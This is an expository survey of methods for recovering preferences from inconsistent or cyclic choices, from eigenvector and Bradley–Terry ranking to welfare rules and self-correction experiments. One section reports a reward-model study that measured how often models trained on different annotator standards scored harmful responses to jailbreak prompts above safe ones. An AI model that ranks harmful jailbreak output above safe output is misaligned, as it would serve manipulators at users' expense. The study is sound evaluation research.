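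Rewarding wins over strong rivals has some merit, and Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, notes that Google's PageRank uses a similar principle to rank web pages. But the eigenvector method can give a different ranking from the same judgements if we ask how much worse each option is instead of how much better, and in the five-option table this puts option 1 first. Csató also gives an example of two people whose judgements of four options are exact opposites, yet the eigenvector ranks the second option above the first for both of them. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) shows that the ranking of two options can flip when the person revises only her comparison of two others. According to *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2019), an option can also fall in the ranking after a judgement changes in its favour. The geometric mean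 has none of these problems.

The numbers used to represent preferences can be arbitrary. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, examine a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station orbiting the Moon. For each pair, the astronauts marked only which feature was more important, or that the two were equal, and the analysts counted each preference as a ratio of 2. When Mazurek and Calvo applied the eigenvector method to six of the features, trash removal ranked just above a room table. When they counted each preference in the same answers as a ratio of 6, the table ranked above trash removal. The order switched at a ratio between 3 and 4.

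Mazurek and Calvo prove that this can't happen with the geometric mean. Strengthening every judgement equally means raising every ratio to the same power, which raises every score to that power and keeps the options in the same order. In the NASA example, the geometric mean gives the table and trash removal equal scores whatever number the analysts use.

These arguments favour the geometric mean over the eigenvector, but they don't show that its ranking is the person's true one. Tran proves that for any two rankings of the same four or more options, there is a table of ratios for which the eigenvector gives one ranking and the geometric mean gives the other, even if the two rankings are exact opposites. The theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary judgements produce such a table.

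Furtado and Johnson (2026), in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*, start from a weaker requirement. They call a set of scores efficient if no other set fits every comparison at least as well and some comparison better. For Ana, any scores that don't overshoot any of her three ratios are efficient, and these include scores for all six rankings. Furtado and Johnson show that there are always efficient scores that contradict the directions of as few comparisons as possible, so an analyst can also require this. For Ana, that leaves the three rankings that tied when the observer kept only her majority answers.

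### The Bradley–Terry model

Least squares doesn't say why a person's choices vary. The Bradley–Terry model is an error model that does. If u(x) is the score of option x, the probability that the person chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y))

If two options have equal scores, she is equally likely to choose either, and she becomes more likely to choose the higher-scoring one as the gap widens. Mistakes are therefore most common between options she likes about equally. The analyst picks the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood.

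At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Ana was offered each option 40 times and chose the walk 22 times, the film 21 times and the book 17 times. Their scores are about 0.13, 0.07 and −0.20, in the same order as under least squares. The model predicts that she will choose the walk over the book 58 per cent of the time, the film over the book 57 per cent, and the walk over the film 52 per cent. The actual figures were 70, 45 and 40 per cent.

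The Bradley–Terry model produces cycles only by chance. If the model were true, results at least as circular as Ana's would turn up about one time in fifteen on a standard statistical test, so many analysts would not reject it. But her choices depend on whether she is tired, and the model treats the resulting variation as random error.

The Bradley–Terry model and least squares can both disagree with the majorities, even when the majorities contain no cycle. Suppose Ana had chosen the walk over the book 11–9, the walk over the film 11–9, and the book over the film 20–0. The majorities rank the walk first, then the book, then the film. But she chose the book 29 times in total and the walk only 22, so both methods put the book first. The Kemeny ranking would put the walk first.

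### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models commonly use the Bradley–Terry likelihood to learn what people want. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to give each response a score that makes their choices probable. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. If the annotators disagree, or judge by different standards, the reward model still gives each response one score.

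*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or Ana's tiredness. It proves that the learned scores rank options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. Ana's Borda counts are 55 per cent for the walk, 52.5 per cent for the film and 42.5 per cent for the book.

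The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any scores, and an equal chance of sampling each pair. If the last assumption fails, the ranking can change. When the observer asked Ana about the walk and the film three times as often, her chance of choosing each option stayed the same, and so did the Borda counts. But the Bradley–Terry scores, like the least squares scores, then put the film first. A developer who samples some kinds of comparison more than others can't rely on getting the Borda ranking.

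Even with equal sampling, the Borda count ignores how strongly people hold each preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, but a few need the information badly. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20 per cent gain 10, mentioning them is worth 1.2 units on average. But four comparisons out of five go against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grants out.

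More data would not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, because people with very different strengths of preference can make the same comparisons. The two rankings agree when hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each option. Ana's tiredness is different because it favours the film in particular. Average utility is also not obviously the right target, since a few people with extreme preferences could decide the result.

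The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. An annotator whose favourite response has one serious competitor can help the favourite by choosing every other response over the competitor, which lowers the competitor's average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on a public data set of conversations with an AI assistant. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both together. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52.4 per cent of the time, the model trained on harmlessness 3.7 per cent, and the combined model 25.1 per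 cent. On ordinary questions, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer. The combined model picked it 68.2 per cent of the time, but had no information about which standard should apply to a given prompt.

Distributional preference learning, the proposed remedy, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters. In the experiment, the score ranges showed much more hidden context in the combined data than in either half, even though the model did not know which half each comparison came from.

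A ranking still requires one number per response, so the designer must choose how to reduce each range to a single number. Using the average didn't help with jailbreaks; the harmful response won 30.5 or 32.1 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the method. When the researchers instead scored each response near the bottom of its range, those rates fell to 20.3 and 13.4 per cent, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A similarly cautious rule would choose the walk for Ana, since it is the only activity she never ranks last, whether rested or tired.

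No method that gives each response a single score can reproduce a cycle. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one a person will choose can. It could predict all three of Ana's majorities correctly, but someone would still have to decide what she should do with her hour.

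## Deciding which contexts count

Ana's observer knows which choices she made when she was tired, information that developers who pool annotators' judgements often lack. Most of the repairs so far ignored this information. An alternative is to attribute her inconsistency to differences between situations, then give some situations more weight than others or ignore some entirely.

### Weighting the contexts

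The simplest way to do this is to multiply every rested choice by a weight w and every tired choice by 1 − w, and to work out the margins again. For ten questions about each pair in each state, Ana's weighted margins are:

- walk over book: 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w
- book over film: 6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4
- film over walk: 6(1 − w) − 2w = 6 − 8w

The walk beats the book at every weight. The book beats the film only if w is above 0.4, and the film beats the walk only if w is below 0.75. Between those values the cycle remains, so the observer needs another repair to break it. Kemeny and least squares then switch their top choice from the film to the walk at different weights.

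| Weight on rested choices | Weighted majorities | First under Kemeny | First under least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Film, walk, book | Film | Film |
| 0.40 to 0.47 | Cycle | Film | Film |
| 0.47 to 0.56 | Cycle | Film | Walk |
| 0.56 to 0.75 | Cycle | Walk | Walk |
| Above 0.75 | Walk, book, film | Walk | Walk |

Pooling the counts amounted to setting w at 0.5, because the observer asked as many questions when Ana was rested as when she was tired. If he had asked four times as many when she was rested, and she had answered in the same proportions, the pooled data would have had no cycle and the walk would have come first.

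One way to set w is to use the share of Ana's free hours in which she is rested. If that share is three in ten, the film comes first. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, see two problems with following whatever a person usually chooses. First, "usually" can be measured in several ways. An analyst could count kinds of situation or how often each kind comes up, and the first count means little because anyone can split one kind of situation into several. Second, people may choose best in a rare situation. Ana might be rested only on Sundays and think most clearly then.

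### Ranking only what no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal uses no weights. They describe each choice by its menu and an ancillary condition, their term for a context, such as the default option or the time of the choice. Their rule puts x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any menu or condition.

The rule ranks nothing when applied to Ana's 60 choices, because she chose every option at least once against every other. If the observer first reduces each state to its majority ranking, the rule puts the walk above the book and leaves the film unranked against both. The observer can then rule out the book when all three are available, but can't use the rule to choose between the walk and the film.

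Before using the rule, the observer has to decide whether tiredness is an ancillary condition at all. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. If a planner must give a person a red car or a green one, the colour is the same whoever chooses, so it is part of the outcome and the planner can sensibly ask which she would choose. "Chosen by her a day in advance" stops being true once the planner decides, so it is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the outcome, and the same goes for Ana's tiredness if she will be tired on the walk itself. Her options are then plans such as "walk if rested, film if tired", and her choices are not inconsistent. But they don't show whether she prefers "walk either way" to "film either way", because nobody has asked her to compare them.

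Ana's tiredness is an ancillary condition if it affects her only while she is choosing, for instance when she decides today what to do next Saturday. Such conditions can change what people choose. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. For the rest of this section, suppose that all of Ana's choices concern next Saturday.

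The rule can't produce a cycle if the person has chosen from every possible menu. Suppose it put A above B, B above C and C above A. Offered all three, she couldn't choose A, because she never does when C is available, and for the same reason she couldn't choose B or C. But she has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible.

Choices between pairs are not enough for this proof. Given only the candidate's three answers to the dean, the rule reproduces her cycle. If the dean also offers her all three jobs at once and she takes the full professorship, the cycle disappears, because she has now chosen the full professorship when the assistant post was available and the rule no longer ranks those two. The full professorship is then the only job with no other ranked above it. If she had taken the associate post instead, the associate post would be the only such job.

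Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can rank more pairs than theirs without overruling some choice. If another rule ranks x above y and theirs doesn't, the person must at some point have chosen y when x was available, and the other rule has to treat that choice as an error.

The drawback is that one slip erases a comparison. Bernheim and Rangel show that their rule comes close to ordinary utility maximisation, but their result requires every choice to be close to the best one available. If Ana took the walk over the book 999 times and the book once, the rule would not rank the two.

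### When the rule contradicts the swaps index

One might expect Bernheim and Rangel's rule to be a cautious version of the swaps index, ranking fewer pairs but never ranking one the other way. Apesteguia and Ballester construct an example in which the two rank a pair in opposite ways. With Ana's activities in place of their letters, a man called Ben makes 100 choices:

- the walk over the book, 49 times
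- the book over the film, 49 times
- the film over the walk, once
- the book from all three, once

The ranking walk, book, film needs two swaps, one for each of the last two choices. Every other ranking puts the book above the walk or the film above the book, so it needs at least 49 swaps. The swaps preference is therefore walk, book, film, and it stays the same as long as the two rare kinds of choice each make up less than a sixth of the data.

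Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the film beats the walk. Ben had both available only twice, and he took the film once and the book once, so he never chose the walk when he could have had the film. The book beats the film because he never chose the film when he could have had the book. The rule doesn't rank the walk against the book, because he has chosen each when the other was available. If Ben can have any of the three, the rule recommends the book, since it is the only option that no other beats, while the swaps preference recommends the walk.

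The difference comes from which choices each method uses to compare the walk with the film. Bernheim and Rangel's rule uses only the two choices from menus that contain both. The swaps index also uses the 98 choices that link them through the book. If Ben slips now and then, it seems unwise to base the comparison on two choices. But if he never slips, then choosing the film when the walk was the only alternative was not a mistake, and his choices involving the book don't change that.

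Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers a person's true ranking if, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse across all the menus that contain both. Many error models meet this condition, including those in which she evaluates options with random error or occasionally picks one she didn't intend. The condition can fail if she overlooks some options entirely, because she may then seldom choose a good one. The theorem doesn't support the swaps preference for Ben, which ranks the walk above the film, because he chose the film once and the walk never when both were available. No other ranking of the three options meets the condition either.

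### Excluding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst exclude some choices before applying the rule, and they call the remaining choices the welfare-relevant domain. Excluding choices can increase the number of pairs the rule ranks but never reduce it, so each exclusion needs a good reason.

The reason they favour for excluding a choice is that the person misunderstood the options. They imagine someone who picks x when he hears the options described and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows that his visual system is impaired, we should follow his choice of x. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices in other situations. The visitors are wrong about the traffic, so we can call their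 choice a mistake without questioning their wish to stay alive.

Bernheim and Rangel find other criteria less convincing:

- An analyst could keep only situations in which the person's choices are coherent. But any single choice is coherent by itself, so the analyst must also decide how small a set of situations is too small.
- The analyst could keep only simple choices between two options. Without the larger menus, however, the rule can cycle.
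- The analyst could ask the person which of her conflicting choices to follow. Her answer is one more choice, made in a situation of its own, and giving it priority needs a justification. Asking her whether it should have priority only moves the problem up a level.

Excluding all of Ana's tired choices amounts to setting w at 1, and excluding all her rested choices amounts to setting it at 0. Neither exclusion is enough for Bernheim and Rangel's rule to rank any of her options. Even when rested, she chose the film over the walk four times in ten, and in each of the other pairs she chose the option she usually rejected twice in ten. The observer would also have to exclude those choices as slips, or go by the option she chose more often in each pair.

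In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of identifying choices to exclude. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the person's information and objectives, and could work out the best option perfectly, would choose differently. The first method checks whether people understood the facts of the decision. The second uses their own reports of how confident they are that they chose well. The third gives them a similar task that has a correct answer. If their choices follow the same pattern in both tasks, the method treats that pattern as an error in the original task too.

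The experiments involved more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, many of them choices between gambles. They studied two well-known patterns. One is the reluctance to take favourable bets even when the stakes are small. The other is the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure prize to a larger prize that is only probable, but switch when both probabilities shrink in the same proportion. Economists disagree about whether these patterns reflect genuine tastes.

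The three methods gave conflicting results. Checking people's understanding gave no reason to treat either pattern as an error. Comparing gambles with the similar tasks suggested that both patterns were errors, while people's confidence suggested that those who didn't show the patterns were making errors. An analyst who relied on the third method would therefore exclude the choices that an analyst relying on the second would keep.

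Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three. In tasks with known answers, the check on understanding missed a substantial share of the choices that people could have improved. Low confidence often meant people weren't sure a gamble would pay off, or liked the options about equally. The parallel between the two kinds of task came largely from people who thought the riskless tasks involved risk. Among people who understood the tasks, the patterns remained strong for gambles but became much weaker in the riskless tasks.

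The check on understanding is the safest of the three for this purpose because it is the least likely to exclude good choices, which are evidence of what the person wants. It may miss errors, but it can still be useful alongside other tests. For Ana it would probably exclude nothing, because she knows what a walk, a book and a film are like. The confidence test might exclude her rested choices between the walk and the film, which split 6–4, although she may like the two almost equally.

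### Modelling how the context distorts choice

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume instead that a person has one underlying ranking, which irrelevant details distort systematically. The analyst proposes a distortion function, which lists, for each possible underlying ranking, all the rankings the person might display. Any underlying ranking that could have produced all the rankings she displayed could be her true one. If no underlying ranking could have produced them all, the analyst rejects the proposed function.

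In their first example, someone chooses among a, b and c, always listed in alphabetical order. On Mondays he ranks them c, a, b, and on Fridays a, c, b. Suppose he takes the first option on the list that is good enough, or the best available if none is, and that his standards vary from day to day. On Mondays he passes over a to reach c, so a is not good enough and c must be better. On Fridays both are good enough, and he takes a because it comes first. The only underlying ranking that fits is c, a, b.

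The conclusion depends heavily on which distortion we assume. Ana's majority ranking is walk, book, film when she is rested, but film, walk, book when she is tired.

| Assumed distortion | Ana's underlying ranking |
|---|---|
| She can reverse two options only if they are next to each other in her true ranking | Walk, film, book |
| She takes the first good-enough option from a list that runs walk, book, film | Film, walk, book |
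| She takes the first good-enough option from a list that runs film, walk, book | Film last, with the walk and the book in either order |

Rubinstein and Salant use the first assumption for small errors of judgement. Under it, the top option in her true ranking must stay above the bottom one in both states. Both of her rankings place the walk above the book, but they differ on every other comparison, so her true ranking must be the walk first, then the film, then the book.

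The other two assumptions differ only in the order of the list. If the walk comes first, Ana passes over the walk and the book to reach the film when she is tired, so the film must be better than both. If the film comes first, she passes over the film when she is rested, so it must be worse than both. An observer who kept no record of the order couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Rubinstein and Salant point out that their method can even reverse a comparison on which all the person's choices agree. In one example, someone ranks four options c, b, a, d once and d, b, a, c another time, with b above a in both. Suppose that whenever he reverses two options from his true ranking, he also reverses everything between them. If his true ranking is c, a, b, d, swapping a and b gives the first ranking and reversing the whole order gives the second. The only other true ranking that fits is d, a, b,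 c, so under this assumption he must prefer a to b. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would put b above a.

### Learning from people the frame does not sway

Goldin and Reck (2018) criticise both approaches in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. Most data sets show each person choosing in only one situation, so an analyst who follows Bernheim and Rangel often can't tell whose choices are consistent, and learns nothing about the people whose choices aren't. Rubinstein and Salant's approach gives different answers under different models, and it is hard to tell from behaviour which model is right. Goldin and Reck's method needs weaker assumptions than a full model, but its conclusions are more modest as a result.

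Goldin and Reck's running example is a company that wants to use customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40 per cent of customers agree when they have to opt in and 65 per cent when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck assume that the default doesn't change anyone's preferences, that customers face one default or the other at random, that anyone who would choose the same under both defaults prefers what she chooses, and that a default can only push people towards the default option.

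The 40 per cent who opt in would then share their data under either default, and the 35 per cent who opt out would refuse under either. The remaining 25 per cent follow the default. Of the 75 per cent who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53 per cent, prefer to share.

The preferences of the other 25 per cent are unknown, so the proportion of all customers who would rather share their data could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent. It is 53 per cent if people who follow defaults are as likely to prefer sharing as people who don't, but Goldin and Reck expect that to be false in many applications. In their data on a workplace pension plan, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. If some people react against defaults, the range for data sharing widens to 5 to 100 per cent.

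We can try the same calculation on Ana by treating each of her free hours as a separate person and tiredness as a default. Given the walk and the film, she chose the film 40 per cent of the time when she was rested and the walk 20 per cent of the time when she was tired. So she would choose the film in 40 per cent of hours whether rested or tired, and the walk in 20 per cent, while in the other 40 per cent her choice depends on her state. She therefore chooses the film in two thirds of the hours in which tiredness makes no difference. By the same method, she chooses the walk over the book in 75 per cent of such hours, and the book over the film in 60 per cent.

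The cycle is still there, and every majority in it is larger than in the pooled counts, where the figures were 60, 70 and 55 per cent. The cycle had to remain because, with two situations that count equally, an option leads among the unswayed choices exactly when it leads in the pooled ones. The method removes the noise that a frame adds to a single comparison, but it can't make three comparisons consistent with each other.

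### Whether there is a preference underneath

Rubinstein and Salant assume that the person has an underlying ranking. Infante and colleagues deny that economists are entitled to assume this. They use the term "preference purification" for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen if her reasoning had been sound. In their view, economists who do this picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, but never explain how that agent thinks or why its preferences should be the same in every context.

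One of their examples is an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Those who chose between the mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12, while those who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. But that doesn't make either figure the right one, and the students couldn't work out which to choose from facts about the mug. The same applies to the workers who chose snacks a week ahead, since they knew what apples and chocolate bars were like and could predict when they would be hungry.

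Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are mistakes. Energy suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. It is reasonable to say these customers really prefer to pay less, because the tariffs have a correct ranking that doesn't depend on how anyone sees them.

Bernheim and Rangel, who wrote before this critique, answer part of it. In their view, "choices provide appropriate guidance because they are choices, not because they reflect something else", so they don't claim to uncover an inner ranking. Their account of mistakes also concerns what people believe about their options, as with the pedestrians, rather than what people want. The drawback is that their rule often gives no answer, including for Ana's choice between her walk and her film.

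An analyst who thinks that people swayed by a default have no real preference on the matter can still use part of Goldin and Reck's method, stopping at the 53 per cent and making no claim about the others. The objection is strongest against Rubinstein and Salant's final example, where the analyst relies on a ranking that the person never expressed to conclude that he prefers a to b.

Bernheim and colleagues still assume that a person has objectives, because they define an improvable choice by reference to them. But they doubt that any evidence could show that someone who understood her options and chose the best by her own standards should have had different standards. They are therefore close to Infante and colleagues on the cases that matter here. Both groups would correct a customer who misreads a tariff, but Ana misread nothing, whether tired or rested, so neither group has grounds for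 discarding either set of her choices.

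## Asking people to resolve their own inconsistencies

An outsider may have no grounds for overruling either set of Ana's choices, but Ana herself might. The statistician Leonard Savage once noticed that his own choices between some gambles broke a principle he had defended. He changed one of them and wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error." Economists have since turned this kind of self-correction into an experimental procedure:

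1. A person makes a series of choices.
2. The researcher looks for choices that together break a principle, such as transitivity, and shows them to her side by side.
3. She can change some of the choices, reject the principle, do both, or leave everything as it is.
4. The researcher records which of them gave way.

If a person changes her choices after learning that they violate a principle, researchers usually conclude that the original choices were mistakes. If she rejects the principle, they conclude that she broke it on purpose. Someone who keeps both her choices and the principle is harder to interpret. The procedure repairs her preferences only when she changes her choices, because someone who rejects transitivity still has cyclic preferences.

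### How often people change their choices

Savage's sure-thing principle holds, roughly, that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. Suppose someone can choose between €15 for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of €24, a 50 per cent chance of €15 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. Both options include a 50 per cent chance of €15. If we replace that shared part with nothing, the choice is between a 50 per cent chance of €15 and a 30 per cent chance of €24. Someone who took the certain €15 should now take the 50 per cent chance of €15, but people often switch to the gamble on €24.

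In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices that tested this principle. They then showed the participants arguments for and against their answers and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the experiment with real money and many more people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that in both studies, people broke the principle systematically only after reading the arguments.

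In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to judge the principles before showing them any gambles. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each principle as a rule illustrated with coloured circles. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant chose black over grey and grey over white, the researchers would choose black over white for her. Participants could accept each rule or make the choice themselves, and either decision could determine what they earned. They also saw the opposite of each rule, which for transitivity meant choosing white over black in the same case. On average, about 85 per cent accepted the standard rules and about 10 per cent accepted the opposites. For transitivity, the figures were 83 and 11 per cent.

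The participants then made 33 choices between gambles picked to provoke violations. Accepting a rule did not help them follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time and the others 24 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Finally, each participant saw every case in which her choices broke a rule she had accepted. There were 468 such cases:

- In 47 per cent, she changed her choices to fit the rule.
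- In 13 per cent, she rejected the rule and kept her choices.
- In 37 per cent, she left the conflict as it was.
- In the remaining 3 per cent, she changed both, or changed her choices in a way that still broke the rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 46 per cent of participants cared enough about consistency that they would have given up a dollar to have their revised choices count for at least one rule. Some of those who left conflicts in place may have been tired. In a separate version of the experiment, where participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at the last.

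Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) ran the experiment closest to Ana's case, in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose among the same five hypothetical retirement investment plans in several formats, such as a tree of decisions at different ages or a simple list of final outcomes with their probabilities. A student who chose differently in two formats had made a reversal, and one who chose in a circle within one format had made a cycle. For a reversal, the computer showed the student both choices and let her change either one, both or neither. For a cycle, it invited her to rank the options, and she could decline.

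Two to four weeks later, 237 of these students repeated the whole procedure with a fresh set of choices. They produced 38.1 per cent of the possible cycles at the start of the first session and 5.3 per cent by the end of the second. Reversals fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent.

One type of reversal did not become less common. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they saw a greyed-out picture of other things that could have happened earlier but had not. Those possibilities made no difference to what each investment would pay, yet these students did not come to see their reversal as a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that for most students the other violations were mistakes, but that this one may reflect what they really want.

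### Pressure towards consistency

A participant who sees two of her answers side by side may guess that the researcher wants them to agree. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that every experiment of this kind carries this risk. As a check, they also invited students to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent. The students revised 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers merely because someone asked. They may still have felt pressure to be consistent, since a student who wanted to look consistent would also have left the consistent pairs alone.

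The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment are a better check, because anyone who was merely obeying rules should have obeyed these absurd ones too. In the laboratory, participants who had accepted an absurd rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 20 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the standard rules. They rejected the absurd rule 35 per cent of the time.

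The check came out differently when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people, focusing on the independence rule and its opposite. The independence rule says that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble should not change that preference. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, the same rate as for the absurd opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people online paid less attention. The comparison is also imperfect, because only a quarter of participants had accepted the absurd rule, and they tended to be those who understood the task less well. Even so, the online results are not evidence that people changed their choices because they found independence convincing.

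Online participants also answered ten puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule 36 per cent of the time and rejected the rule 17 per cent of the time. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. We would expect the opposite pattern if the people who changed their choices had thought harder and seen their mistake.

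Herweg and colleagues set out to remove the features of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design that might have favoured the rules. Critics had argued that sensible rules look especially attractive beside absurd ones, and that participants saw no argument against them. The new experiment, at the University of Bonn in 2022, differed in several ways:

- Participants saw no absurd rules.
- The researchers called each rule a "choice assistant".
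- They did not tell participants that their choices were inconsistent, only what the assistant would have chosen.
- Participants could revise all their choices, whether or not they had accepted the rule or broken it.
- They reviewed all their choices relevant to one rule together.

The gambles also gave people a possible reason to make circular choices. In one set, a random draw had three possible results, each with a probability of 30 or 40 per cent, and the gambles paid as follows.

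| | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble 2 | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble 3 | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose a participant hates finding out that she missed a much larger prize. Between gambles 1 and 2, she may choose gamble 2, because with gamble 1 she might get €5 when she could have had €14. Between gambles 2 and 3, she may choose gamble 3, because with gamble 2 she might get €3 when she could have had €9. But between gambles 1 and 3, she may choose gamble 1, because with gamble 3 she might get €9 when she could have had €24. Her choices form a cycle, and her wish to avoid regret explains each one.

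Fewer people accepted the rules in this experiment. On average, 61 per cent accepted each rule, and 68 per cent accepted transitivity. The revised version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), counts a violation as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the rule and accepted it at the end, and as intentional if she kept breaking the rule and rejected it at the end. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted one of these definitions were intentional.

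According to the paper's summary, 52 per cent of classifiable participants broke at least one principle on purpose. That is 55 people, or a little under a quarter of the 237 in the main experiment. Another 26 never broke a principle, and 26 corrected every violation. The other 130 did not fit any group, often because they accepted a principle and went on breaking it.

The word "intentional" may also be too strong. Someone who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counts as having broken it on purpose, although she might have been bored. In 29 per cent of the intentional cases, the person had accepted the rule at first and rejected it after seeing her choices, which does look deliberate, but in the rest she had never accepted it.

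Regret doesn't seem to explain the results either. Another 112 participants saw the gambles as Nielsen and Rehbeck had shown them, with each gamble's prizes and probabilities listed separately. This hid which prizes went together, so participants could not tell when they would miss out on a larger one. But the proportion of intentional violations of transitivity was, if anything, higher, at 83 per cent compared with 73 per cent.

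The two research teams also counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied only people who had accepted a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their main results to people who had accepted the rule, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73 to 43 per cent, which is not reliably different from an even split. Each approach has some merit, because the restriction leaves out everyone who disliked the rule from the start, but those people never had a principle of their own to violate.

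The next table compares the experiments on transitivity, using only participants who had accepted the rule. It separates two kinds of violation that Nielsen and Rehbeck counted together. In the first, a participant chose inconsistently between one gamble and different sums of money. For example, she might have taken $14.50 over the gamble but the gamble over $15, which is a cycle because she surely prefers $15 to $14.50. In the second, her choices among three gambles formed a cycle. The row for the Bonn experiment covers only the 112 participants who saw Nielsen and Rehbeck's display.

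| Experiment | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Rejected the rule | Kept both | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, gamble or sums of money | 32 | 22 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, three gambles | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Herweg and colleagues, three gambles | 42 | 0 | 13 | 27 | 2 |

Most of the transitivity violations that people corrected in the first experiment were slips involving a dollar or less, so they are weak evidence about someone in Ana's position. Among the cycles of three gambles, participants in the first experiment corrected five of nine, and those in the second corrected none of 42. Nine cases is a small sample, but a difference this large would be surprising by chance. Both teams adapted these gambles from the same 1991 study and illustrated the transitivity rule with the same picture, so the difference probably comes from other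 parts of the procedure.

The objection about pressure therefore has some support, since how often people correct a cycle seems to depend heavily on how the researcher presents it. But Herweg and colleagues changed many things at once, including the language of the experiment, so we cannot tell which changes mattered. The version with fewer corrections also may not show what people really think, because participants who see no reason to reconsider may leave a mistake uncorrected.

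### Which choice gives way

Even if everyone corrected their cycles freely and thoughtfully, researchers would still need to know which answer each person changed. Someone who takes $14.50 over a gamble and the gamble over $15 can decide that the gamble is worth less than $14.50 or more than $15. Both make her choices coherent, but they rank the gamble differently.

In their tables, Nielsen and Rehbeck report whether people changed their choices or rejected the rule, but not which choice people changed. They say they did not design the experiment to show whether revised choices were more or less cautious, since they had picked the gambles to provoke violations.

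Benjamin and colleagues estimated the students' risk aversion before and after the procedure to see whether the revisions shifted it in one direction. Their model treats departures from a utility function as random errors. The variance of these errors fell by 70 per cent, so the revised choices fitted a utility function much better. But they found no systematic change in average risk aversion, although their estimates were imprecise. If most students had resolved their conflicts by giving up the riskier choice, the average should have risen.

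The method can work even if different students give up different choices, because they may want different things. A student's revisions reveal something stable about her if she would resolve the same conflict the same way on another day. Otherwise, the method has replaced one inconsistency with another that nobody has yet noticed. We could test this by giving each student the same conflict twice, some weeks apart. Herweg and colleagues let participants revise each choice only once, and most of the Cornell students who returned saw different sums of money the second time.

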